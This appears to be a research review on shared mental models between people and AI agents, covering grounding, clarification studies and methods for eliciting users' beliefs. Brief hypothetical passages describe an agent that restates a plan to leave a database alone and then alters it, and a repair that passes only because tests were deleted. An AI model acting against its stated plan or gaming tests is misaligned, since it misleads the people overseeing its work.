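The framework uses the notation BELIEVES(A, φ) whether A is a rescuer or a robot. One objection is that the robot merely stores a formula. On this view, saying that it "shares" the rescuer's understanding credits it with something it lacks, and may lead people to expect the same good sense from it as from a colleague.

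In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) use the word "understands" operationally. An agent's understanding of some part of the work means the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and explicitly excludes "humanlike subjective comprehension". They distinguish people's mental models, the machine's representations, and whether the actions of the two are compatible.

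This reply works as long as people take "understand" to mean only what the operational definition states. An agent that understands the release rule in this sense has a record of the rule and acts on it. A human colleague who understood the rule would also see its purpose, and might hold back a repair that passed only because someone had deleted the tests. The definition gives no reason to expect the agent to do the same, so its behaviour in such cases has to be tested.

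There are at least three standards for saying that a person and a system share a model: they have the same internal representation, they give the same answers, or they act compatibly. Three hard cases show how they can meet one standard but not another.

| Case | Same representation | Same answers | Compatible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system reaches a person's answers by an alien process | No | Yes, on the questions asked | Yes, in familiar situations |
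| A system has no model of its user | No | Only about the task | Yes, if the user adapts |
| A language model states the plan and acts against it | Hard to tell | Yes | No |

A person and an AI system can make the same choices by different processes. For example, a programmer decides which fault to repair first by considering how many customers it affects. A program trained on her past decisions picks the same faults by counting exclamation marks in the customers' reports. Their choices match until a calm customer reports that payments have stopped working. Requiring the same internal representation would rule out this program, but it would also rule out most human teams. Two of the soldiers in Lim and Klein's study, for example, could have reached the same ratings by different routes. It is better to ask more varied questions, including some about calm customers.

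**No model of the user.** A simple script releases every repair that passes its tests. The programmer knows this and keeps unfinished work where the script can't release it, so the two never conflict. But the script has no expectations about her, so only she adapts. Their answers about the task may match, but the script has no answers about the team to compare with hers. It seems clearer to say that she has an accurate model of the script than that the two share one.

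A person and an AI system need more than matching answers to share a mental model. For example, an agent might correctly repeat the plan to leave a database alone, then alter the database. Its answers match the programmer's, but the programmer wrongly expects the database to stay unchanged, and the purpose of a shared model is to prevent such wrong expectations.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a milder form of this failure. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant accepts this and adds the causes, but the memo still reads like a pitch to the board.

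Lin and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on writing, planning and coding tasks. Both did worse when the clarification came after an ambiguous request than when it came first, although the final information was equivalent. Pro's success rate fell from 50% to 43% and Flash's from 55% to 46%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in coding as in writing, perhaps because an early assumption gets built into the structure of a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results. Lin and colleagues note that the order effect might partly reflect the weight models give to recent text. Explicitly cancelling the first interpretation reduced the traces, which supports their view that it still affected the models' responses.

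For coordination, a person and an AI system giving the same answers is good evidence of a shared model only if the system also acts in line with its answers. Compatible actions alone are not enough, because they may result from luck or from one side doing all the adapting.

### Common ground

People usually find and fix such mismatches by talking. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants in a conversation share, and establishing it is called grounding. Common ground only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, whereas a shared mental model outlasts the conversation.

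Talking can also build lasting shared models, particularly when people disagree. Andrews and colleagues cite research in which teams that argued through their different interpretations tended to develop shared models, but merely building on each other's ideas was not linked to developing them.

Researchers study grounding by counting grounding acts, the remarks people use to establish that they understand each other. If the programmer writes "Send out the login repair", a colleague might ask for clarification ("The one from today?"), acknowledge the request ("Will do") or ask a follow-up question ("Shall I tell the customers?"). If the colleague sends the wrong one, the programmer can repair the misunderstanding ("No, I meant yesterday's").

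Early chatbots did little of this. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 human conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charitable giving. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, and it never asked for clarification in the conversations about emotional support or giving. The paper attributes part of the gap to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly.

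Two years later, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Its headline finding is that people clarified in 6% of turns and the chatbots in 2%. This difference does not by itself show that the chatbots ask too little, because it compares users with assistants. In a separate collection where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns, although the two collections are hard to compare because the tasks differed.

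Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, against 3% with the human assistant. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human. Misunderstandings tended to persist. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the user's previous message had also dealt with one. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

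The same paper introduces RIFTS, which uses 1,740 real requests to test whether a model asks a question when it should. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was, so they almost always answered without asking.

But the test depends on a debatable view of when a question is needed. A program chose the requests by predicting how users would respond, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. One request that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather just get an answer. Still, using a similar program to tell a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask raised its score substantially, to 54%.

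### Repairing a misunderstanding

Asking fewer questions would matter less if users could rely on correcting mistakes afterwards. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 short maths problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, for example because a necessary number was missing. After each answer they replied with "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

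All five models answered 85% to 98% of the solvable problems correctly, but responded appropriately to only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones. Many of the wrong responses pointed out what was wrong with the problem but still gave a number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 70% of its wrong responses and Phi-4 in 42%.

For repair to work, a model that is challenged should change its wrong answers and keep its right ones. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct ones. A user would therefore learn little about who was right just from whether the model changed its answer.

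How the user objected also affected whether Claude corrected itself. After wrongly answering an unsolvable problem, it did so in 34% to 46% of cases if the user only expressed doubt, but in 13% if the user suggested 36 as the answer. People who suspect a mistake often propose their own answer, which in this case made correction less likely. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so these figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for describing current systems.

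Pairs of AI agents have similar trouble with each other. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each with part of the information or tools needed for a puzzle. The pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles overall. Their success rate ranged from 34% when one copy had to describe abstract shapes to the other to 80% when they compared two versions of a scene. Pairs that failed typically kept using an approach after feedback had shown it did not work. Instructions aimed at the observed failures raised the success rate to 70.5% in another 200 conversations.

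No people took part, so the result applies only to the AI's side of a conversation. Some of the failures were also perceptual, since an agent that misreads a shape will describe it badly however well it handles common ground.

More grounding acts would not necessarily mean more agreement. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that clarifying questions may make users feel understood even if the answer that follows is wrong. The chatbot logs suggest a similar risk. The assistants produced many acknowledgements, but users often had to correct them, so "I understand" from a chatbot is weak evidence of common ground.

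### How agreement drifts

Even real agreement may not last. During 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed three groups that worked with AI agents for months.

One small scientific team kept its notes, definitions and plans in a store that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent would ask the team questions one at a time. Three people gave different answers to one question. The team settled such differences by talking around the screen, but much of what they said never reached the agent. When one specialist passed agent-written code to another, the code often showed what the agent had done but not why.

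The second was a machine-learning team whose members reconciled their views at regular planning and review meetings. Between meetings, they thought they were pursuing the same goal but interpreted it slightly differently. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

The third group was Lindley and colleagues themselves, who used a shared workspace they call the Assembly. It held written goals and plans as well as 186 meeting transcripts. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the team's aims kept changing in meetings, so an agent could follow a goal the team had dropped.

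From these cases and earlier research they derive the idea of coordination continuity: how well collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. They describe a cycle of four stages, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Build: the programmer and her manager agree that repairs go out once they pass their tests, and she writes this in a file that the agent reads.
2. Act: the agent releases repairs on that basis.
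3. Drift: after a bad release, the two people decide that every repair also needs a security check, but nobody changes the file.
4. Rebuild: someone notices, and the people and the file come back into line.

During the third stage, the agent still has an accurate record of what the programmer wanted last month. A test of sharing last month would have given a perfect score, so any such score needs a date. Giving the agent more documents may not help if some are obsolete. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that background files made coding agents more expensive to run without generally improving their results.

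The framework describes these problems, but nobody has yet tested whether using it prevents them. Lindley and colleagues call their cases illustrative. The groups they studied were small, one was their own, and they used AI tools to help analyse the interviews. The cases show that drift happens in such teams, but not how often it causes harm.

Constant checking would take too much effort, so they propose checking mainly at "consequential moments". These occur when someone is about to act on a plan or record that may be out of date, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For example, before releasing a repair to customers, the agent could ask whether passing the tests is still enough. It wouldn't need to ask this each time it edits a file.

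## Asking users how they think a system works

A colleague could have found the programmer's mistake before the repair by asking her whether the agent could read her password file, but only someone who already suspected the mistake would have thought to ask. Researchers usually have to find out what users believe without knowing in advance which beliefs are wrong.

Elicitation means capturing a person's mental model in a form that others can examine. Researchers can ask people what they think or infer the model by watching what they do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that neither approach gives a direct view of the model. Interviews, thinking aloud, teach-back and drawing rely mainly on asking, so they depend on how well people can describe their own thinking. In Norman's terms, researchers obtain their own model of the user's model. *Waypoints on a journey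 of discovery*, which introduces a collection of studies on how people understand their environment, warns that the choice of tool can affect what researchers measure.

### Interviews

In an unstructured interview, the researcher has a topic but no fixed questions. He might ask the programmer what it is like to work with the agent, then follow up on whatever she mentions. This suits the early stage of a study, when nobody knows which beliefs matter. It relies on people being able to put their mental models into words and bringing up the important parts unprompted. The results are hard to compare, because if one programmer talks about passwords and another doesn't, they may disagree about passwords or the subject may not have come up.

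In a structured interview, everyone answers the same questions in the same order, so researchers can count the answers. This assumes that researchers already know which parts of the mental model to ask about, and that each question means the same thing to everyone. Two programmers may both say that the agent reads "the whole project", but one means every file in the folder and the other means the version recorded in Git. According to Andrews and colleagues, a central difficulty is that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. For example, a researcher who didn't know that agents can open files that Git ignores would have no reason to ask about those files.

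In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone the same main questions but can also pursue unexpected answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI*, interviewed 21 people this way about chatbots and the services around them. They found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot among those services. People had a simpler and more consistent picture of "third-party" chatbots such as ChatGPT than of "first-party" ones such as Google Gemini, and they trusted the third-party services more and had fewer concerns about them. The paper attributes the higher trust to the simpler picture, but interviews can't rule out the reverse, that people who trust a service feel less need to think about how it works.

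Questions can also change the user's mental model. Andrews and colleagues note that asking how fast a car can accelerate suggests that acceleration matters, and that asking how trustworthy an AI system is may make someone more sceptical of it. Likewise, if an interviewer asks the programmer whether the agent obeys her privacy settings, she may start to think of .gitignore as a privacy setting. Interviewers can reduce this risk by starting with broad questions, using the person's own words and leaving specific topics until later.

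### Remembered incidents and thinking aloud

When people describe a system in general terms, they may just repeat its advertising. Asking about a particular incident helps them recall what they actually expected. The interviewer picks a recent incident, establishes the sequence of events, and asks at each point what the person expected, what they noticed and why they acted as they did. Surprises are especially informative because they show where the person's prediction failed.

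This method assumes that people used their mental model during the incident and can remember how. It misses errors that nobody noticed. The programmer would remember the login repair as a success, so she would not mention it if the interviewer asked about a time when something went wrong. What people learn later can also change what they remember. If she had since read that agents can open ignored files, she might sincerely misremember having had doubts at the time. The interviewer could use a log of the session to correct her account of what the agent did, but not her account of what she thought.

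In thinking aloud, people say whatever comes to mind while they use the system, and the researcher mostly just reminds them to keep talking. Norman used this method with his calculator users. The method depends less on memory, and it captures expectations as they form, such as "Now it'll run the tests." It assumes that people consciously use their model as they work and that speaking does not alter their thinking. It misses assumptions that are too familiar to come to mind. For example, the programmer would not say "It can't see my passwords" during a repair.

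Agents pose another problem because the user may give one instruction and then wait an hour while the agent works. Researchers can question the user during the wait. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, lists questioning users during a task among the usual ways to study their mental models. But a user asked "Why did it do that?" may invent a theory in order to answer.

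*Chatbot Experience*, from the news and technology research centre CNTI, used both methods with people who use chatbots at least once a week. Interviewers asked them to share their screens and think aloud while using a chatbot, and to go through earlier conversations saved in their history. With a saved conversation on the screen, people don't have to remember what they typed or how the chatbot replied.

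Thinking aloud can suggest why people behave as they do, but confirming this takes other evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) listened to people think aloud as they answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Three features of the model's responses seemed to affect how much people relied on it: explanations, inconsistencies in those explanations, and sources. The researchers then isolated these features in a controlled experiment with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance.

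### Teach-back and drawing

In teach-back, the user explains the system to someone else, often an interviewer who plays a beginner. The listener can ask for clarification but does not correct mistakes. Because an explanation has to connect one step to the next, it can reveal gaps in understanding that answers to separate questions would miss. It may also include advice, which shows how the user would act on their beliefs or have others act on them.

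Teach-back assumes that a mental model is a connected account that one person can pass on to another, which favours people who are good at explaining. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and generate language. A halting explanation may therefore reflect a lack of vocabulary rather than a lack of understanding. Someone may also say "It uses a neural network" without knowing what that implies. The interviewer can check by asking what the system would do differently if it didn't use one. Explaining can also create beliefs, because people who find a gap in their explanation are tempted to fill it.

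In a drawing task, the researcher asks the person to draw on a blank sheet everything involved when the system carries out a task, with arrows showing what passes between the parts. The person talks while drawing, and the researcher asks what each part does. Drawings suit questions about where things are and where information goes. For example, Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lee and Lee that used drawings to learn how people picture the surroundings of a voice assistant.

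Asking users to draw a system assumes that their mental models are at least partly pictorial. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) gives some support for this, citing evidence that many people use mental images to reason about complex systems and that diagrams help people understand them. But conditions such as "It opens that file only if the repair needs it" are hard to draw. Researchers can also misread symbols. A user who draws a cloud may think their data sits on a distant computer, or may only be drawing the internet the way people usually do. And because drawings are expected to show parts and connections, users who know only what a system does may make up a mechanism. Researchers can make this less likely by inviting users to write "don't know" in any box they can't fill in.

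### An interview about the coding agent

A short semi-structured interview can combine several of these methods. Suppose a researcher interviews the programmer a few hours after the login repair, before anyone has discovered the leak. He has the agent's log, which records that the agent opened the password file, but he doesn't show it to her yet because that would change her beliefs. He also avoids mentioning .gitignore until she does.

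1. He starts with an open description, asking what happens between giving the agent a task and getting the result. She answers that it reads the project, works out what to change and runs the tests. She doesn't mention passwords, and he can't yet tell what she means by "the project".
2. He asks about a recent case, the morning's repair. She remembers that the agent opened the login page and a settings file. The log lists five files, so she either did not see the other names or has forgotten them.
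3. He asks what the agent would do if she created a new file and requested a change to it before recording it in Git. "It would find it at once," she says, so she doesn't think that the agent sees only Git's copy. Next he asks what it would do if a repair needed the database password. "It would have to ask me. That file's in .gitignore, so it can't see it." When he asks how she knows, she says, "My search tool works the same way."
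4. For teach-back, he asks her to explain the agent as if he had joined the team that day. She says it sends the AI company "the bits of code it needs" and "wouldn't go poking around". She advises him to list anything private in .gitignore.
5. He asks for a drawing. She draws her laptop and the AI company, joined by an arrow labelled "my question". The password file is on the laptop, behind a wall. When he asks whether anything else travels along the arrow, she adds "code".

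These answers narrow down her error. She already knows that text leaves her computer, so telling her about the company's servers would not correct it. She needs to learn that .gitignore doesn't affect which files the agent can open.

The order of the questions affects how strong each answer is as evidence. The user didn't mention passwords in her own account of the agent, before the interviewer raised them in the third step, so she probably doesn't see the agent as a threat to them. But by the fourth step, his question had already brought passwords to mind, so her advice about private files is weak evidence that she would say the same to a real newcomer.

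At the end, he shows her the log and tells her to replace the passwords, because it would be wrong to leave her with a harmful mistake for the sake of the data. But if he interviews her again next month, her beliefs will reflect his correction, so he won't be able to tell what she would have learned from the agent alone.

### From transcript to claims

To analyse the interview, researchers split the transcript into individual claims about the system. They give the same code, or label, to claims that have the same meaning but different wording. They can then compare each claim with what the system does.

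| Claim | Her words | Kind of model | Comparison with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read files that Git has not recorded | "It would find it at once" | Functional | True |
| It cannot read files listed in .gitignore | "It can't see it" | Functional | False |
| It sends text to the AI company | "The bits of code it needs" | Structural | True, but it sends the text of any file it opens |
| It treats .gitignore as her search tool does | "My search tool works the same way" | Analogical | False |
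| It is discreet | "Wouldn't go poking around" | Anthropomorphic | Too vague to test |

Counting the user's true and false claims would make her mental model look about half right, but it would not show that believing one of the false claims exposed her passwords, while the true ones made little difference to her.

A researcher's coding may reflect their own expectations, so a second person often codes the same material independently. For example, two coders might each read 40 statements from several interviews and mark those in which the user says that the agent cannot read ignored files.

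| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 4 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 26 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 statements, or 85%. But most of the statements are about something else, so the coders would often agree on "no" by chance. Coder A says yes to 30% of the statements and coder B to 25%. If they gave these answers at random, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, applies the same correction for chance as in the example of the two pairs of programmers:

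κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.63, the coders would want to look at the six statements they coded differently. One might be "It only works with what's in the project", which coder A took to exclude ignored files. They could count only statements that mention such files, then try the new rule on statements neither has seen, because reusing the same 40 would mostly test whether they remembered their discussion.

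Even coders who agree perfectly may have misread the programmer in the same way. The researcher can also show her the list of claims and ask whether it matches what she meant, but he should do this before he shows her the log.

Some qualitative researchers don't calculate an agreement score. In reflexive thematic analysis, an approach developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, researchers accept that coding is interpretive. They discuss codes with colleagues to challenge and improve each other's interpretations, rather than to show that anyone would have produced the same codes.

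Checking the claims requires testing the agent as well as reading a transcript. The log proves that the agent can open the password file, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers could put a made-up password in an ignored file, repeat the repair ten times with the same version and settings, and read the logs. If the agent opened the file in three runs, the programmer's claim would be false, although the other seven runs would have given her no reason to doubt it. Logs cannot settle every structural claim. For example, researchers may have to rely on the AI company's own documents to learn what it does with the text after receiving it.

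### How researchers choose a method

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families. In the first, researchers lead the conversation through interviews and written open questions. In the second, participants lead it through thinking aloud and teach-back. The third is structured judgements, such as prediction tests, and the fourth is things people make or arrange, such as drawings and sorted cards.

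*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies by Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, examined how researchers define and elicit mental models and what kind of model each method presupposes. It found that some studies aimed to evaluate people's understanding of a particular system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems. A researcher can check a belief about one agent, such as "This agent can't read ignored files", against that agent, but a general belief such as "AI tools respect ignore files" may be true of some tools and false of others.

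All four kinds of model in the review (functional, structural, analogical and anthropomorphic) appear in the programmer's interview, but a different method might have picked up only one or two. A prediction test, for example, could show that she expects the agent to skip the password file, but not that she got the idea from her search tool, which someone would need to know to explain her mistake to her.

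According to the review, researchers' choice of method depends more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on their theory of what a mental model is. This was particularly true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles. Such habits can distort a field's picture of its users. If researchers only ask people to predict outputs, they will find functional models and miss whatever else participants have in mind.

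The review derives nine practical guidelines from these findings to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and reflect on the assumptions behind them. Someone planning to interview the programmer could begin by stating whether the study is about this agent or coding agents in general, what will count as a mental model, and why they expect talking or drawing to reveal it.

Using several methods also helps. *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication* reviews 44 articles, many of which combined techniques such as interviews, free drawing and sorting tasks. It lists the researcher's influence on participants among the difficulties. *Metrics for Explainable AI* concludes from the evidence that different methods can converge on the same model. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Interviews and teach-back both depend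 on what people can put into words, so a belief that appears in both could still be one the person made up while talking.

### What users compare agents to

People often make sense of a new system by comparing it with something familiar. Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025), in *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, asked 24 people to look for information with Gent, an AI agent that breaks a problem into steps, gives a reason for each one, consults outside information and cites its sources. Over four tasks, people's mental models centred on how Gent resembled a search engine. They often had little insight into the language model or the software around it, both of which affected Gent's steps. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 17 of the 24 talked about search and only nine mentioned concepts such as language models.

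Those nine brought the subject up, but others may also have known about it. According to the summary, all the participants worked for a large technology company, so some may have thought it too obvious to mention. A direct question would have shown who knew, but it would also have revealed to the others that Gent used a language model. An interviewer can learn both who brings the subject up unprompted and who knows about it by asking the open question first and the direct one last.

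Specialists use comparisons too. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft employees for 45 to 60 minutes each. All had built or experimented with multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager. The researchers asked them to describe multi-agent AI and how they used it in their daily work, and to discuss its capabilities and limitations. The participants compared the agents to a team of experts, the front and back offices of a business, tradespeople on a building site, and a personal shopper who deals with specialised shops. Some also compared them to software components.

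These comparisons can give people wrong expectations. Participants reported that one agent's errors could feed into another's work and that agents sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which may surprise someone who thinks of the agents as a team and expects them to catch each other's mistakes. Someone who thinks of them as software components may expect the same input to produce the same output, which it does not reliably do.

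Naik and colleagues analysed the interviews by drawing a cognitive map for each participant, a diagram of the concepts in that person's answers and the links between them. They identified 89 codes from the maps and grouped them into themes for each question. They derived four themes about what multi-agent AI is from 16 codes, which came from seven participants. Three of the four metaphors in their summary came from a single participant. The study is therefore better evidence of the range of comparisons people make than of how common each one is.

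The same person can also express more than one of the four themes. The participant who supplied those three metaphors described agents as offices trying to satisfy a customer, but elsewhere as components with a defined set of skills. A researcher who assigned each person to one mental model would have missed part of how this participant thought about agents.

### What people say and what they do

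In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals from their own institution, all experienced users of AI agents, to imagine handing over a project that would take a few months. Each person spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI system. The researchers varied which came first, then interviewed participants about the differences.

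Participants' instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human colleague. Petridis and colleagues compare the instructions for the colleague to a compass, because they gave a direction and left the route open. The instructions for the AI specified outputs in detail, and many participants also listed approved sources of information and points at which the AI had to stop and report.

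Two of the researchers coded the recordings independently, reconciled their codes through discussion and identified four beliefs about AI. Participants thought that AI follows instructions literally but not their purpose, that it keeps going unless something stops it, that it has extensive knowledge but may misapply it, and that its capacity is practically unlimited. One engineer worried that an AI told only to "use a database" might choose one that would be very hard to maintain. He expected a human colleague to realize that the project needed something simpler.

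People may write more for an AI because they doubt that it will infer what they want, or because they think it can read any amount without effort. One participant said she would not give a colleague 5,000 files at once because reading them would take too much of the colleague's attention. The compulsory check-ins are clearer evidence of doubt, since there is little point in ordering an AI to stop and ask if you expect it to anyway. But doubt may not be the only reason for them, as some participants hoped that check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up.

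Asking the same person for two documents also encourages them to make the documents differ. Varying the order controls for practice and tiredness, but not for a participant's sense that the researchers want a contrast. Another study could avoid this by having one group write only for a colleague and another only for an AI.

Nobody gave the instructions to an AI system, so the study recorded the participants' beliefs without testing whether they were right. Some of these beliefs may also be specific to their workplace. Petridis and colleagues suggest that participants treated AI as free partly because they worked for a large technology company, where they rarely saw the cost of computing.

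People's statements about what they want need the same caution. In Brachman and colleagues' study, according to the summary, 16 of the 24 participants wanted more detail about how Gent worked, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. The other five may not have noticed the details, may have wanted something different, or may have felt that asking for more was the right answer to give a researcher. A follow-up question could help explain why they didn't open them.

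Naik and colleagues asked participants what the phrase "transparency practices in multi-agent AI" brought to mind. Participants said transparency was important for building trust, tracing errors and detecting leaks. These answers show what participants associate with transparency when someone else raises it. Their accounts of difficulties they had met, which included agents whose workings they could not see, are better evidence that they cared about it.

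### When the system changes between interviews

Petridis and colleagues told participants to imagine an AI system built on the best models then available (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7). Participants drew on their past experience, some of it probably with older systems. Newer models have since replaced all three. The belief that AI cannot infer what people want may have been accurate for the systems participants remembered, but less accurate for the ones they were told to imagine, and even less accurate for today's.

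One question Sanchez and colleagues set for their workshop is how to study mental models that keep changing. Researchers first need to record the system's version, its settings and the date of each interview. They can also interview the same people repeatedly, asking each time what they believe, how they know and what has changed their minds.

Repeated interviews may themselves teach people about the system. After a researcher asks the programmer about ignored files, the programmer may start to watch for them in the log. To estimate this effect, researchers could interview one group in both March and June and a similar group only in June. If the first group knows more in June, the March interview may be the reason.

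Records of how people use a system can provide evidence of their mental models between interviews. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that data from people playing games with an AI can reveal parts of their mental models that they don't consciously report. But Andrews and colleagues warn that workload, stress and tiredness also affect behaviour. If the programmer stops checking which files the agent opens, she may have come to trust it, or she may just be busy.

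Researchers also have to test the system again whenever they repeat the interviews. Suppose that in May the agent's maker blocks it from opening files listed in .gitignore. In June the programmer says, as she did in March, that the agent can't read her password file. Her answer is now correct, although she has learned nothing.

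## Inferring a user's model from sorting and prediction tasks

An interview captures only what a user can put into words. Researchers can learn more by giving her a task whose results depend on her mental model, such as grouping concepts, predicting what the system will do or deciding when to pay for something better than its output. They then infer her model from the pattern of her answers, but the inference may be wrong if their assumptions about what produced that pattern are wrong.

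### Sorting, mapping and rating concepts

In card sorting, people put cards with concepts written on them into piles that make sense to them. The piles don't record why people grouped the cards that way. For example, if 15 of 20 programmers put "password file" and ".gitignore" in one pile and "coding agent" in another, they may think that .gitignore protects the passwords from the agent, or they may have put the first two together just because both are files.

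In a concept map, the person joins the concepts with lines and labels each line with a relation such as "protects" or "sends text to". The labels make the links clearer, but the person again has to find the right words. Someone who is good at diagrams can also draw a tidy map of a system they barely understand.

Researchers can also ask people to rate how closely related each pair of concepts is. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four concepts need six ratings. Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989), in *Network Structures in Proximity Data*, preferred this kind of indirect evidence to asking people which concepts should be connected, because people may not have access to the structure of their own knowledge. But *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* classes all such methods as introspective. Both positions are partly right, because the programmer has to judge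 how related two things are but doesn't need to know what pattern her judgements form. Like structured interviews, ratings cover only what researchers thought to include.

### From ratings to a network

Schvaneveldt and colleagues developed a procedure, Pathfinder, that turns such ratings into a network. It treats each rating as a distance, with a short distance between closely related concepts. It starts with a link between every pair, then removes a link if some indirect route between the two concepts is shorter. A route made of links w₁ to wₖ has the length

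W = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r)

If r is 1, the length of a route is the ordinary sum of the lengths of its links. Researchers usually set r to infinity, which makes a route as long as its longest link. Only the order of the ratings then matters, so a rating of 8 has to mean "less related than 4" but doesn't have to mean "half as related". A second setting, q, limits how many links a route can have, and researchers usually set it high enough to have no effect.

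Suppose the programmer and a security engineer who knows the agent well each rate every pair of four concepts from 1 (closely related) to 9 (unrelated). The links that remain are in bold.

| Pair | Programmer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and AI company | **1** | **1** |
| .gitignore and password file | **2** | **3** |
| Agent and .gitignore | **3** | 8 |
| Agent and password file | 8 | **2** |
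| .gitignore and AI company | 7 | 9 |
| Password file and AI company | 9 | 4 |

The programmer's direct link between the agent and the password file has a length of 8. The route through .gitignore has links of 3 and 2, and its length is the longer of the two, 3, so Pathfinder removes the direct link. Her network is a chain with .gitignore between the agent and the password file. In the engineer's chain, the agent connects directly to the password file, and .gitignore is at the far end.

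The usual measure of overlap divides the number of shared links by the number of distinct links in the two networks, counting each shared link once. Lim and Klein's army study used this measure. The programmer and the engineer have three links each and share two, so their overlap is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Since the engineer is an expert, this overlap measures the programmer's accuracy.

An overlap of 0.5 is weak evidence of agreement in such a small network, because a random chain of three links through these concepts would have a 50% chance of sharing at least two links with the programmer's chain. *Pathfinder 9.0*, the manual for the current software, describes a correction that subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

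The number also doesn't show what the links mean. Both people connect .gitignore with the password file, but the programmer thinks it hides the passwords from the agent, while the engineer knows that it only keeps them out of Git's records. An engineer who had often warned people that .gitignore does not restrain agents might therefore rate .gitignore and agents as closely related. That engineer's network would look more like the programmer's, although the two hold opposite beliefs.

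In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method could detect the effect of a few minutes' training. They gave 48 undergraduates 13 slides about flying vehicles and a fictitious autopilot. For half the students, the last three slides explained more about the autopilot, including two things that could make its collision avoidance fail. For the rest, those slides covered unrelated matters such as economic impact. The students then rated eight concepts.

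Students with the extra information had networks more similar to one another (.35 against .30) and shared more links with the network the researchers expected from the training (5.2 against 4.4). But their overlap score with that network was not significantly higher (.37 against .32), because the score also counts links found in only one of the two networks.

The ratings were noisy. The students rated each pair twice and gave different ratings more than half the time. Pathfinder users also check coherence, which is high when concepts that someone rates as closely related have similar ratings with the other concepts. Only 58% of students in the group without the extra information reached the minimum for adequate coherence, compared with 79% in the other group. On a ten-question true/false quiz, the groups averaged 5.3 and 6.3, while guessing would average 5. The students had learned little,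 so the study is a hard test of the method.

*Measuring mental models* (Rowe and Cooke, 1995) provides better evidence that ratings capture something useful. It compared four methods on a troubleshooting task. Politowicz and colleagues report that people's ratings of 11 components predicted how well they did, as did an interview in which they listed the system's parts and connections from memory. Each predicted performance independently of the other, which suggests that they capture partly different knowledge.

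### Predicting what the system will do

A network of concepts can't show directly whether someone knows how the system will behave. Forward simulation tests this by asking a person to predict the AI system's output for a given case. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, define it in three steps, given here with simpler symbols:

- y = f(x): the system, f, produces the output y for the case x.
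- e = g(x, y, f): an explanation method, g, produces the explanation e.
- u = h(x, e): the user, h, estimates the output from the case and the explanation.

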